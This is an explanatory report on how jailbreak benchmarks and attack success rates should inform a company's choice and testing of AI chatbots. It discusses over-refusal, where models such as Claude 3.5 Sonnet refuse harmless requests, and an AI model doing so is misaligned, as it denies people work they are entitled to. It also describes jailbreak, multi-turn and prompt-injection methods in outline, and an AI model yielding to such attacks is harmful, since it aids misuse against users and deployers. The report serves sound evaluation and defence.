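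Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, built jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Their software combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand. They first tried the candidates on small samples of requests, then tested only those that did well on the full set of 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. AI judges scored the answers to decide whether each attack had succeeded.

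| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-built candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About one random candidate in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Far more of the expert's candidates worked on Grok 4.5 (77%), even though the expert had not designed them for that model. The dollar figures are therefore what an attacker with FAR.AI's software and no particular skill would pay.

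The $58 figure depends on what counts as a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but the technical report counts a jailbreak as universal if it passes the threshold in at least one domain. In biology, the expert's candidates produced no universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, while the announcement gives a cost of $24 for cyber threats. Anyone quoting the leaderboard in a board paper should use the technical report's definition.

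Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 stopped all ten, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 overall. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors. The Opus 4.8 result is reassuring for Fable 5's customers, because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's classifiers blocked.

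FAR.AI chose not to test attacks that adjust to a model's responses, which can be more effective against well-defended models but cost much more to run. Its tests used plain conversations, so they don't cover agents, and they also leave out discounts, defamation and hate speech. The judges missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the counts for the two weaker models may well be too low. All four models now have successors. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out, and a buyer should check that the entry is for the version on offer.

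FAR.AI is independent in that none of the companies it ranks runs it. However, it tests models for many frontier developers before release, so a careful buyer would want to know which of the ranked companies it works with.

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if attackers can't use these known, readily available types of jailbreak to get reliable, practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Timm and colleagues say that a model can pass and still be insecure, but that one that fails lacks defences other developers already use. The standard is therefore useful for screening models before buying them. A company planning to offer the public a general-purpose assistant has good reason to reject a model that fails, or at least ask the provider what it has fixed since. A company that wants a model to summarise its own meetings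 can reasonably ignore the result. Even the weaker models refused nearly all the harmful requests when nobody used a jailbreak, so its staff would be unlikely to notice the difference.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass one test and fail another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had earlier found one in every round of its own tests. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had published the institute's findings on 9 July and worked to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported.

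In a 3 August article, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cited a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and called it the most recent one found in an advanced model. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he knew the leaderboard's result. The article doesn't give the date of the discovery, and they may be referring to the institute's work.

The two results are compatible because the testers used different methods. FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks from the outside and moved on when they failed, while the institute's experts could see why an attempt had failed and design a better one. A model can easily withstand a fixed list of attacks but fail against attacks that experts keep improving.

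FAR.AI's random sample of 1,000 combinations was also too small to rule out universal jailbreaks. Its building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of these, or about 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time, so the random search alone can't rule out that many. The real number is probably much lower, since the expert's 500 candidates also failed, but it may not be zero.

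The same caution applies to providers' own null results. When Fable 5 launched, SecurityWeek reported that outside researchers in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and had found none. The narrow jailbreak reported within days did not contradict that result, because the researchers had been looking for a universal one.

A null result is still useful to a buyer who considers which attackers could have succeeded where the testers failed. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that attackers reusing public methods would have struggled to jailbreak GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Most people who try to misuse a company's chatbot are no more skilled than that, and the criminals in Cisco Talos's logs mostly just claimed to have permission. A company that expects a well-funded team to target it should give more weight to the institute's findings and assume that such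 a team will succeed.

### Harms closer to everyday business

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, covers more of the harms that could embarrass an ordinary company. Maple and colleagues tested eleven categories, including hate, defamation, privacy, sexual content, self-harm and non-violent crime. They criticise FAR.AI's leaderboard for omitting several of these categories, which general-purpose products do encounter.

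Across eight open-weight models, 11.08% of responses to 264 harmful prompts (24 in each of 11 categories) were unsafe. When the same prompts were rewritten using known jailbreak methods, the share rose to 18.65%.

The difference is what they call the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe responses without a jailbreak − safe responses with one

The gap here is 88.92% minus 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. Because only the wording of the harmful request changes, the gap measures how much the jailbreak adds to the failure rate. Reporting only the 18.65% failure rate with jailbreaks would make them look responsible for all the failures, when the rate was already 11.08%, more than half of that figure, without them.

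A model can still be unsafe if jailbreaks raise its rate of unsafe answers only slightly. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 2% of plain harmful requests and 10% of jailbroken ones, while another gives them to 20% and 22%. The second model has the smaller gap, at two points rather than eight, but the first is safer in both conditions. A company should look at the rate for plain requests before the gap, especially for a public chatbot.

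The gap also differed between small and large models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smallest, which have up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Since the average across all eight was 7.57, the five larger models must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. In that last case, they might also refuse harmless requests that resemble one. Maple and colleagues recommend checking a model's general ability alongside its safety scores, because a model that does nothing would still score as perfectly safe.

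A company thinking of hosting a small open-weight model should take the 21-point figure seriously, though it comes from only three models and the benchmark paper calls it tentative. A company renting Claude or GPT should not apply any of these figures to its own product, because the benchmark included no closed models. The prompts were also single, text-only messages, so the benchmark doesn't cover images, agents or longer conversations, such as a customer spending an hour pressing a shop's chatbot to break its rules.

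The published results include each model's overall grade and gap, but combine all eight models when they break results down by type of harm, so a buyer can't see how a particular model handles hate speech, for example. Maple and colleagues withheld the breakdown for each model because they could not yet give reliable margins of error for it. Across the eight models combined, violent crime and indiscriminate weapons showed the largest increases. The automated judges tended to label safe answers unsafe, so the two headline percentages may be somewhat high.

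MLCommons brings together companies and universities. Staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the benchmark, and all three companies have an interest in the results of such tests. The wide membership makes it harder for one company to shape the rules in its favour. MLCommons also keeps the exact attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass.

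### Scores for the newest models

For models released in the past few weeks, the best public source is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, a security company, runs its own tests on new models and posts the results, often while buyers are still deciding whether to upgrade. Two of the tests measure how well guardrails hold against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, in single messages and in longer conversations. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds.

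| Model, with date of report | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

In the biological test, about one attempt in 34 succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and one in 16 against Gemini 4 Neon. Attackers can try more than once, so a persistent one would succeed more often than these rates suggest. The difference between these rates and FAR.AI's zeros doesn't show that OpenAI's models have got worse, because Gray Swan counts every break, while FAR.AI counts only methods that work on most of a domain. A model could therefore fail occasionally in Gray Swan's test and still pass FAR.AI's.

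Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which one they are facing. It has paid out more than $1 million in prizes. The November 2026 competition drew 4,508 participants, who made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. All the successes came from 1,179 skilled or persistent participants, about a quarter of the total.

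Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. This protects the scores, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The company has a commercial interest in buyers taking jailbreaks seriously, though this is less of a concern because not all of its scores are alarming.

The difference between Astra and Neon shouldn't decide which model a furniture shop uses. A company that sells a general assistant to the public has more reason to consider it, because someone may use its product to seek this kind of help.

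### Findings that stay private

Much of what researchers know about jailbreaks is not public. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to report jailbreaks related to weapons, but require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement covers even problems the company has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 does let researchers publish, once they have agreed on the timing with the company.

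Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the maker of Grok about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Both authors are campaigning for better reporting channels and chose examples that support their case, but readers can easily check their account of who accepts reports against the companies' own rules.

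A buyer who ranks providers by counting news stories about jailbreaks can therefore get the order backwards, because a provider that invites reports and allows publication will seem to have more problems than one that ignores them. It makes more sense to ask each provider where outsiders can report a jailbreak, how quickly it fixed the last serious one, and whether it will tell customers about the next one.

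### Matching the evidence to a decision

Before relying on any result, a company should check that the tester used the same model version, and the same layers around it, that the company will deploy. If either differs, the result is still useful, but only for a rough comparison between providers.

| Source | Decisions it can inform | What the company still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Providers' system cards, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic | Whether to upgrade; whether strict classifiers will get in the way of legitimate work | How the model behaves with the company's own prompt, data and tools |
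| UK AI Security Institute findings, as OpenAI reports them | Whether to design for a skilled attacker who gets through | How likely such an attacker is to target the company |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard and Minimal Standard, from Timm and colleagues | Which models to rule out for a public general-purpose assistant or a security product | Whether the result holds for the current version; everyday harms such as false promises |
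| MLCommons benchmark, from Maple and colleagues | Whether a self-hosted open-weight model needs extra guardrails | How well those guardrails work, especially in long conversations |
| Misuse tests from Gray Swan | Which of the newest models to shortlist where weapons misuse is a realistic concern | Whether the company's own settings weaken the model's guardrails |

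## What an attack success rate does and does not show

Most of the published scores are attack success rates. Copying one directly into a company's loss estimate can mislead, because the rate depends on which attacks the testers chose, how many tries they allowed and who judged the answers, as well as on the model. Testers also calculate the rate in different ways. Some divide the number of successes by the number of attempts. Others divide the number of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked by the total number of harmful requests, which usually produces a higher rate from the same answers.

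### How a small rate grows with repetition

Gray Swan's score of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons applies to a single attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With an attack success rate of 1.4%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986^100).

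| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

On these assumptions, a chatbot that locks visitors out after ten tries cuts each visitor's chance of a successful jailbreak from 76% to 13%. If ten visitors each use all their tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 76%.

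Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some harmful requests succeed much more easily than others. Suppose the 1.4% is an average over 100 requests, two of which succeed 70% of the time while the other 98 never do. After 100 attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded with only the two easy ones, which is 2% of the requests rather than the 76% the formula gives. The formula is right for the whole set only if all the requests are equally hard.

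In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in data from repeated attacks on Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests. Each individual request followed the formula, but the average success rate rose much more slowly because a few very resistant requests held it down.

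The gap between the formula's result and the measured rate can be large. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on a prompt injection against an agent operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives an attacker a more than 99% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

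Putting an average rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate the danger. Testers can try to fix this by estimating each request's chance of success separately, but this can understate the danger, because a request that never succeeds in the test is given a zero chance of succeeding in any number of later attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the result of 1,000. Predictions made by estimating each request separately were off by 12 percentage points on average. In one case the prediction was 67% when the true figure was 89%.

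Their own method assumes that the chances follow a flexible statistical curve, the Beta distribution, and fits that curve to the test results. This gives a formula for extending a test of n attempts per request to a larger number N:

share broken after N ≈ 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests are very hard to break. If 40% of requests have broken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70% will have broken after 1,000. The method's average error was under 2 percentage points, but Feng and colleagues tested it on only two fairly small models. They also compared two attacks and found that the one that did better on the first attempt was behind by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts may therefore not hold for an attacker who tries many times.

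None of these formulas accounts for people changing their behaviour. An attacker who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the next try, and a provider can cut the attempts short by closing the account. A company estimating its losses would do best to treat the 76% as a warning of how high a 1.4% success rate could rise over repeated attempts.

### What zero successes prove

A supplier may report that its testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, statisticians ask which value of p would produce an unbroken run of n failures only 5% of the time:

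(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper 95% confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The bound is about 10% for 30 attempts, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass a 300-attempt test without a failure about once in 20 tests. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a test with no failures in 300 attempts does not rule out that a persistent attacker will probably break the model.

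The attempts also have to be independent. A tester who sends ten requests 30 times each has 300 results but only ten requests. If requests differ as much as the evidence suggests, those results are strong evidence about the ten requests but weak evidence about others. With n set to 10, the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of all such requests that are breakable.

A larger problem is that the bound applies only to the kind of attack sampled. For the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests, reported in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts against Fable 5, or 0.04%. Chance can hardly have distorted a figure from a sample that large. Yet when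 the attacking software could revise its prompt after each refusal, it succeeded on 5.02% of the same requests, more than 100 times as often. Part of the difference arises because each of these searches sent several prompts but counted as one attempt.

Attacks designed for one particular model can succeed even more often. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a prompt-injection test on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the test's tasks and tried them on others, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, but repeating the existing attacks, however many times, would not have revealed the 81% success rate.

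### When the judge is wrong

A test with thousands of answers usually needs an AI judge, and AI judges make mistakes. To measure how many, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*JailMeter*, July 2026) ran 11 jailbreak methods on GPT-4o mini, discarded the answers that contained an open refusal, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. They counted an answer as a success only if it was on topic, clear and complete. Their figures imply that 73 of the 330 answers, or 22%, met that standard.

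They then gave the same answers to judges from earlier research. One judge counted about 305 of the 330 answers as successful attacks and another counted none, so the reported attack success rate could have ranged from 0% to 92% depending on the judge.

A judge that followed HarmBench's written instructions did better. It had an accuracy of 79.70% (the share of all labels that were right), a precision of 52.68% (the share of its reported successes that were real) and a recall of 80.82% (the share of real successes that it caught). Only one set of whole numbers fits:

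| | Judge's label: success | Judge's label: failure |
|---|---|---|
| 73 real successes | 59 | 14 |
| 257 real failures | 53 | 204 |

The judge's specificity, the share of real failures that it labelled correctly, is therefore 204 out of 257, or about 79%. An accuracy near 80% may sound tolerable, but it is disastrous for measuring a rare event. The rate that a judge reports is:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

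Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers, or 2%, are real successes. The judge catches about 16 of them but also mislabels about 202 of the 980 failures as successes. The tester therefore reports about 218 successes, a rate of about 22%, and more than nine in ten of them are false alarms.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can turn the equation round:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

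With the figures above, that is 1.2% divided by 60.2%, which gives back the 2%.

The correction is unreliable when the true rate is low. Because Huang and colleagues' sample had only 257 failures, the judge's real specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 84%. At 84%, the same reported 22% would imply a true rate of about 9%. At 74%, the formula gives a negative number, which means only that the judge is too inaccurate to measure a rate that small.

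The judge's error rates also have to come from answers similar to those in the test. Huang and colleagues left out open refusals because almost any judge can recognise them, but in most tests of a strong model they are the majority. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were plain refusals that the judge labelled correctly, the reported success rate would be about 3% rather than 22%. The 22% is therefore what to expect on hard cases, and nobody should apply a specificity of 79% to an ordinary test without checking that it holds there.

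The same correction for judge error does not suit every model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Franco's results suggest that judge errors also differ between models in practice. A panel of five AI judges rechecked every success that a first judge had flagged and confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the model and the attack. The first judge varied between runs, which may explain part of the range. The panel members also disagreed with each other, with one rating 20% of the answers harmful and another 66.5%.

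Huang and colleagues' judge, also called JailMeter, was 97.27% accurate. Even with its error rates, a true attack success rate of 2% would be measured as nearly 4%. Huang and colleagues also wrote the labelling rule that the judge follows, so it may do less well under another definition of success. When a decision depends on a low rate, a person should read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest. At a true rate of 2%, that may be only a few dozen answers.

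### Comparisons that reverse

Buyers mostly use these rates to compare one model or guardrail with another. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the errors in such comparisons often don't cancel out. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both estimate it accurately, and well-known studies violate both conditions.

In one published comparison, a new jailbreak method had an attack success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The new method drew 392 answers from the model for each request and kept the most promising, while the established method drew only one. With 392 independent tries per request, a method that works only 1% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests. The figures may be correct, but they don't show that the new method is better.

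Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, without a jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, with the model's settings adjusted to vary the answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88% with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but most of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

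Some of the 160 requests were also harmless. One was about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests on political activities. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse safety score, even though it should answer them.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested how much the choice of method can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests for each, and scored the results with three judges. The simplest judge counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model that assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing.

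Of the eight attacks, one that relied on translation into less common languages had the highest success rate under the simplest judge, at 96.0%, and the lowest under the language model judge, at 2.7%. The scores differed because the model often translated the harmful request back into English, neither refusing it nor carrying it out. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 final answers they checked.

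The number of tries allowed could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against one model, an attack with up to 25 tries per request had a 64% success rate, while another with one try had a 32% success rate. When both had up to five tries, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. The first attack also had fewer starting points in the second comparison, so the number of tries may not explain all of the change.

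Finally, they sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without any jailbreak. The three judges found that 100%, 80% and 50% of the requests succeeded at least once, while an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The language-model judge had found no successes when each request was tried once, so repetition did produce real successes, though fewer than any of the judges reported. More tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes will, over 50 independent tries per request, count 39.5% of requests as successful even if every try failed.

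The study used small models, two of them several years old, and a language-model judge that nobody has checked against human labels. The researchers also did not repeat the full experiment. Companies should not use any of the percentages in an estimate for Claude or GPT, but they can use the reversals as a reason to reject any comparison whose two sides had different judges or different numbers of tries.

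### One message or a whole conversation

A single-message test cannot reproduce the hour of argument that won the British shop's customer a discount. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report from May, Conley and Chang (2026) measured both single-message attacks and attacks within longer conversations on 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single messages. They also made a total of 6,986 attacks across all the models in longer conversations, where the attacker could react to the model's replies.

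| Model | Success rate, single message | Success rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off look equally weak against single-message attacks, but in conversations Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same rate on single messages, but GPT-5.4's rate is more than double Claude's in conversations. Eight of the models had a gap of more than 15 points between the two tests, and for three of those, all from Amazon, attacks succeeded less often in conversations. A company that chose a model for a customer chatbot by its single-message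 score could easily have picked the wrong one.

The Grok rows show that a setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Turning on reasoning, which has the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations. A company that turns reasoning off to save money or speed up replies may unknowingly weaken its guardrails.

The gaps do not isolate the effect of conversation, because Conley and Chang used different collections of attacks for the two tests. They deliberately included single messages with high success rates, so the Amazon models may simply have been vulnerable to the single-message collection. The conversation figures are also less certain than they would be with independent attacks, because the average of 466 attacks per model came from fewer than 100 conversations. This uncertainty could change the ranking of models a few percentage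 points apart, but it could not explain a difference between 8% and 88%.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters that a deployer would add, and they did not recheck the success labels. Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when buyers worry about models' own defences. Newer versions have replaced most of these models, so the table is more useful for designing tests than for choosing which model to buy.

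### Questions to ask of a quoted rate

Suppose a supplier tells a furniture shop that only 2% of attacks on its chatbot succeed. The shop can learn more by asking six questions than from the figure.

- How many attempts did each request get, and does the rate count attempts or requests? A supplier that logged its attempts can show how the share of broken requests grew with each further try. If the curve was still climbing when the test stopped, the final figure is a minimum.
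- Did the attackers send single messages or hold conversations? For a bot that strangers can argue with all evening, the shop needs the second figure. For a tool that reads one form and returns one answer, the first may be enough.
- How hard did the attackers try? The shop should ask whether they could see refusals and adapt, and how long they spent.
- Who judged the answers, and how often was the judge wrong? The supplier should know the judge's recall and specificity on answers from this model. If it wrongly flags 2% of failures, a reported 2% may consist entirely of mistakes.
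- Which version did they test, and with which settings? On the two kinds of attack that Franco ran against all three models, 2.72% succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The later test used a newer attacking model, which may account for some of the rise, but a company that had upgraded could not have relied on the old figure.
- What counted as harm? CAISI's average of 57% over five prompt-injection tasks covered both sending a harmless email to a stranger and running a malicious program on the user's computer. Averages like that give a nuisance the same weight as a disaster.

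## Testing the company's own deployment

A company that runs its own test chooses the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, so it doesn't have to guess at them as it does with a supplier's figure. It can also test the whole application its customers will use, including the model's system prompt, its filters, the data it can read and the actions it can take. Testing the model alone wouldn't show whether the application misquotes the company's prices, because the model wouldn't have the price list.

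A mid-sized bank wants to put a chatbot in its app (the bank and all its figures are invented). The chatbot answers questions about fees, cards and loans. It can see the logged-in customer's balance and recent payments, and it can freeze a card, but it can't move money. The bank expects 480,000 conversations a year.

### The failure list

The bank starts by listing the outcomes it cannot accept. Staff who handle complaints, fraud and compliance should help write the list, because they know which mistakes have cost money before.

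The provider's rules add some entries to the list. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any personal recommendation to buy an investment, and any decision to refuse a loan, before it takes effect. It also requires customer chatbots to disclose that they are AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit giving tailored advice that needs a licence without involving a licensed professional, and automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. The bank could therefore lose access to the model if its chatbot tells a customer which fund to buy.

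"Gives bad financial advice" is too vague to score. Each failure has to be defined specifically enough that two people would recognise it independently. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, has a separate checklist of four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, which judges use to score the answers. The bank can manage with one or two questions for each type of failure.

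| Outcome the bank cannot accept | Checkable failure |
|---|---|
| One customer sees another's data | The answer contains any detail from dummy accounts the testers have set up |
| A false promise about money | The answer states a rate, refund or fee waiver that the bank does not offer |
| Unreviewed advice or credit decisions | The answer names an investment to buy, or tells the customer that a loan is refused |
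| Abuse, or help with fraud | The answer insults someone, or contains material a fraudster could use |
| Honest customers turned away | The chatbot refuses a harmless question or avoids answering it |

The AI disclosure needs no attack. Somebody can open the app and look.

### Permission from the provider

Before anyone tries to jailbreak the chatbot, the bank needs to read its provider's terms, because most providers treat jailbreaking as misuse. Anthropic bans deliberately bypassing its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and may throttle or suspend accounts it suspects of breaking the rules. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, though it allows model evaluation within limits and can grant exceptions case by case. Google's general terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, ban jailbreaking except as part of Google's own testing programmes.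 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bans intentionally circumventing safety filters but also requires customers who use its AI for consequential decisions to have appropriate testing in place.

Microsoft is more permissive. Its rules for security testing encourage customers to try to bypass AI restrictions, including those in a system prompt, provided they stay inside their own account. The same rules apply to testers they hire. Customers still may not generate excessive automated traffic or access anyone else's data. Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously". It lets them produce otherwise prohibited content for this purpose, but only for internal evaluation and reporting.

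A cloud provider's permission to test may not be enough, because Anthropic's policy also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. A bank that uses Claude through Microsoft should ask both companies for permission.

It is less clear how much of the bank's test needs permission. Asking the chatbot for a refund it shouldn't promise tests the bank's own rules and looks like ordinary product evaluation, but asking it for help with fraud also tests the provider's guardrails. The bank should describe both tests in one written request and let the provider decide which need permission. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers gave outside testers comprehensive protection, so an informal assurance from a sales contact offers the bank little protection.

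An unannounced test can also look like a real attack. For models such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google Cloud keeps logs of all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's provider use automated tools to scan them for abuse. Google may then contact the customer, and may suspend access if the behaviour continues. AWS may run similar checks for violations of its own rules and the model providers' rules, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

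The request should name the account, the testers, the dates, the expected number of messages and the kinds of harm involved. A separate test account makes it less likely that a suspension will take down the live chatbot. The bank should declare that account, though, because Anthropic also bans creating extra accounts to avoid detection. If the provider says no, the bank can still test its own rules and rely on published results for the rest.

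### Harmless twins

A chatbot that refused every request would pass every jailbreak test. To catch this, the testers pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject, in similar words, that asks for something customers are allowed to have. If the harmful request asks the chatbot to promise a refund of an overdraft fee, the harmless one asks how to apply for one.

FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues, measures both jailbreak risk and over-refusal, which earlier benchmarks often measured separately. Expert red-teamers wrote 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and a harmless version of each. One harmless prompt asks for an account of a famous Boston robbery in 1950, while the harmful version asks how the thieves could defeat today's security systems. Each of the 26 models got a risk score and an over-refusal score, both out of 100, with lower being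 better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk but 21.8 for over-refusal, the worst over-refusal score of all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.29 for risk and 1.4 for over-refusal, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05 and 0.06. A buyer who saw only the risk scores would have missed how often Claude refused harmless requests.

The results for those three models suggest that a model can't be made safer without also refusing more harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a biology benchmark, cites similar evidence from an earlier benchmark, OR-Bench, which found that across 32 models, those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones.

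However, a more recent study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). With only 21 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off may still exist. But the results for individual models show that safety is possible with a low refusal rate and not guaranteed by a high one.

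| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata is worse than Qwen on both measures. These are small models that the bank wouldn't use, but a company choosing a model still needs to measure both, because one that does well on both may be available.

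The trade-off is much harder to avoid within a single filter, because a stricter setting blocks more safe requests along with more harmful ones. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports that its filter catches 78.6% of harmful requests when allowed to flag 5% of safe ones, and 88.6% when allowed to flag 10%. Suppose the bank got the same rates, and 1,000 of its conversations each year contained an attack. The stricter setting would catch 100 more attacks and interrupt about 24,000 more honest customers. Ordinary banking questions are probably easier to recognise as safe than the safe requests in a benchmark, so the real number of interruptions should be lower, but it would still exceed the number of extra attacks caught.

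The bank can put a price on these interruptions:

yearly cost of over-refusal = harmless requests that resemble the twins × share refused × cost of each refusal

The first term matters because the twins are deliberately awkward, and most customers just want to check their balance. If 5% of conversations resemble the twins, that is 24,000 conversations a year. If each refusal leads to a £5 phone call, each percentage point of over-refusal on the twins costs the bank £1,200 a year.

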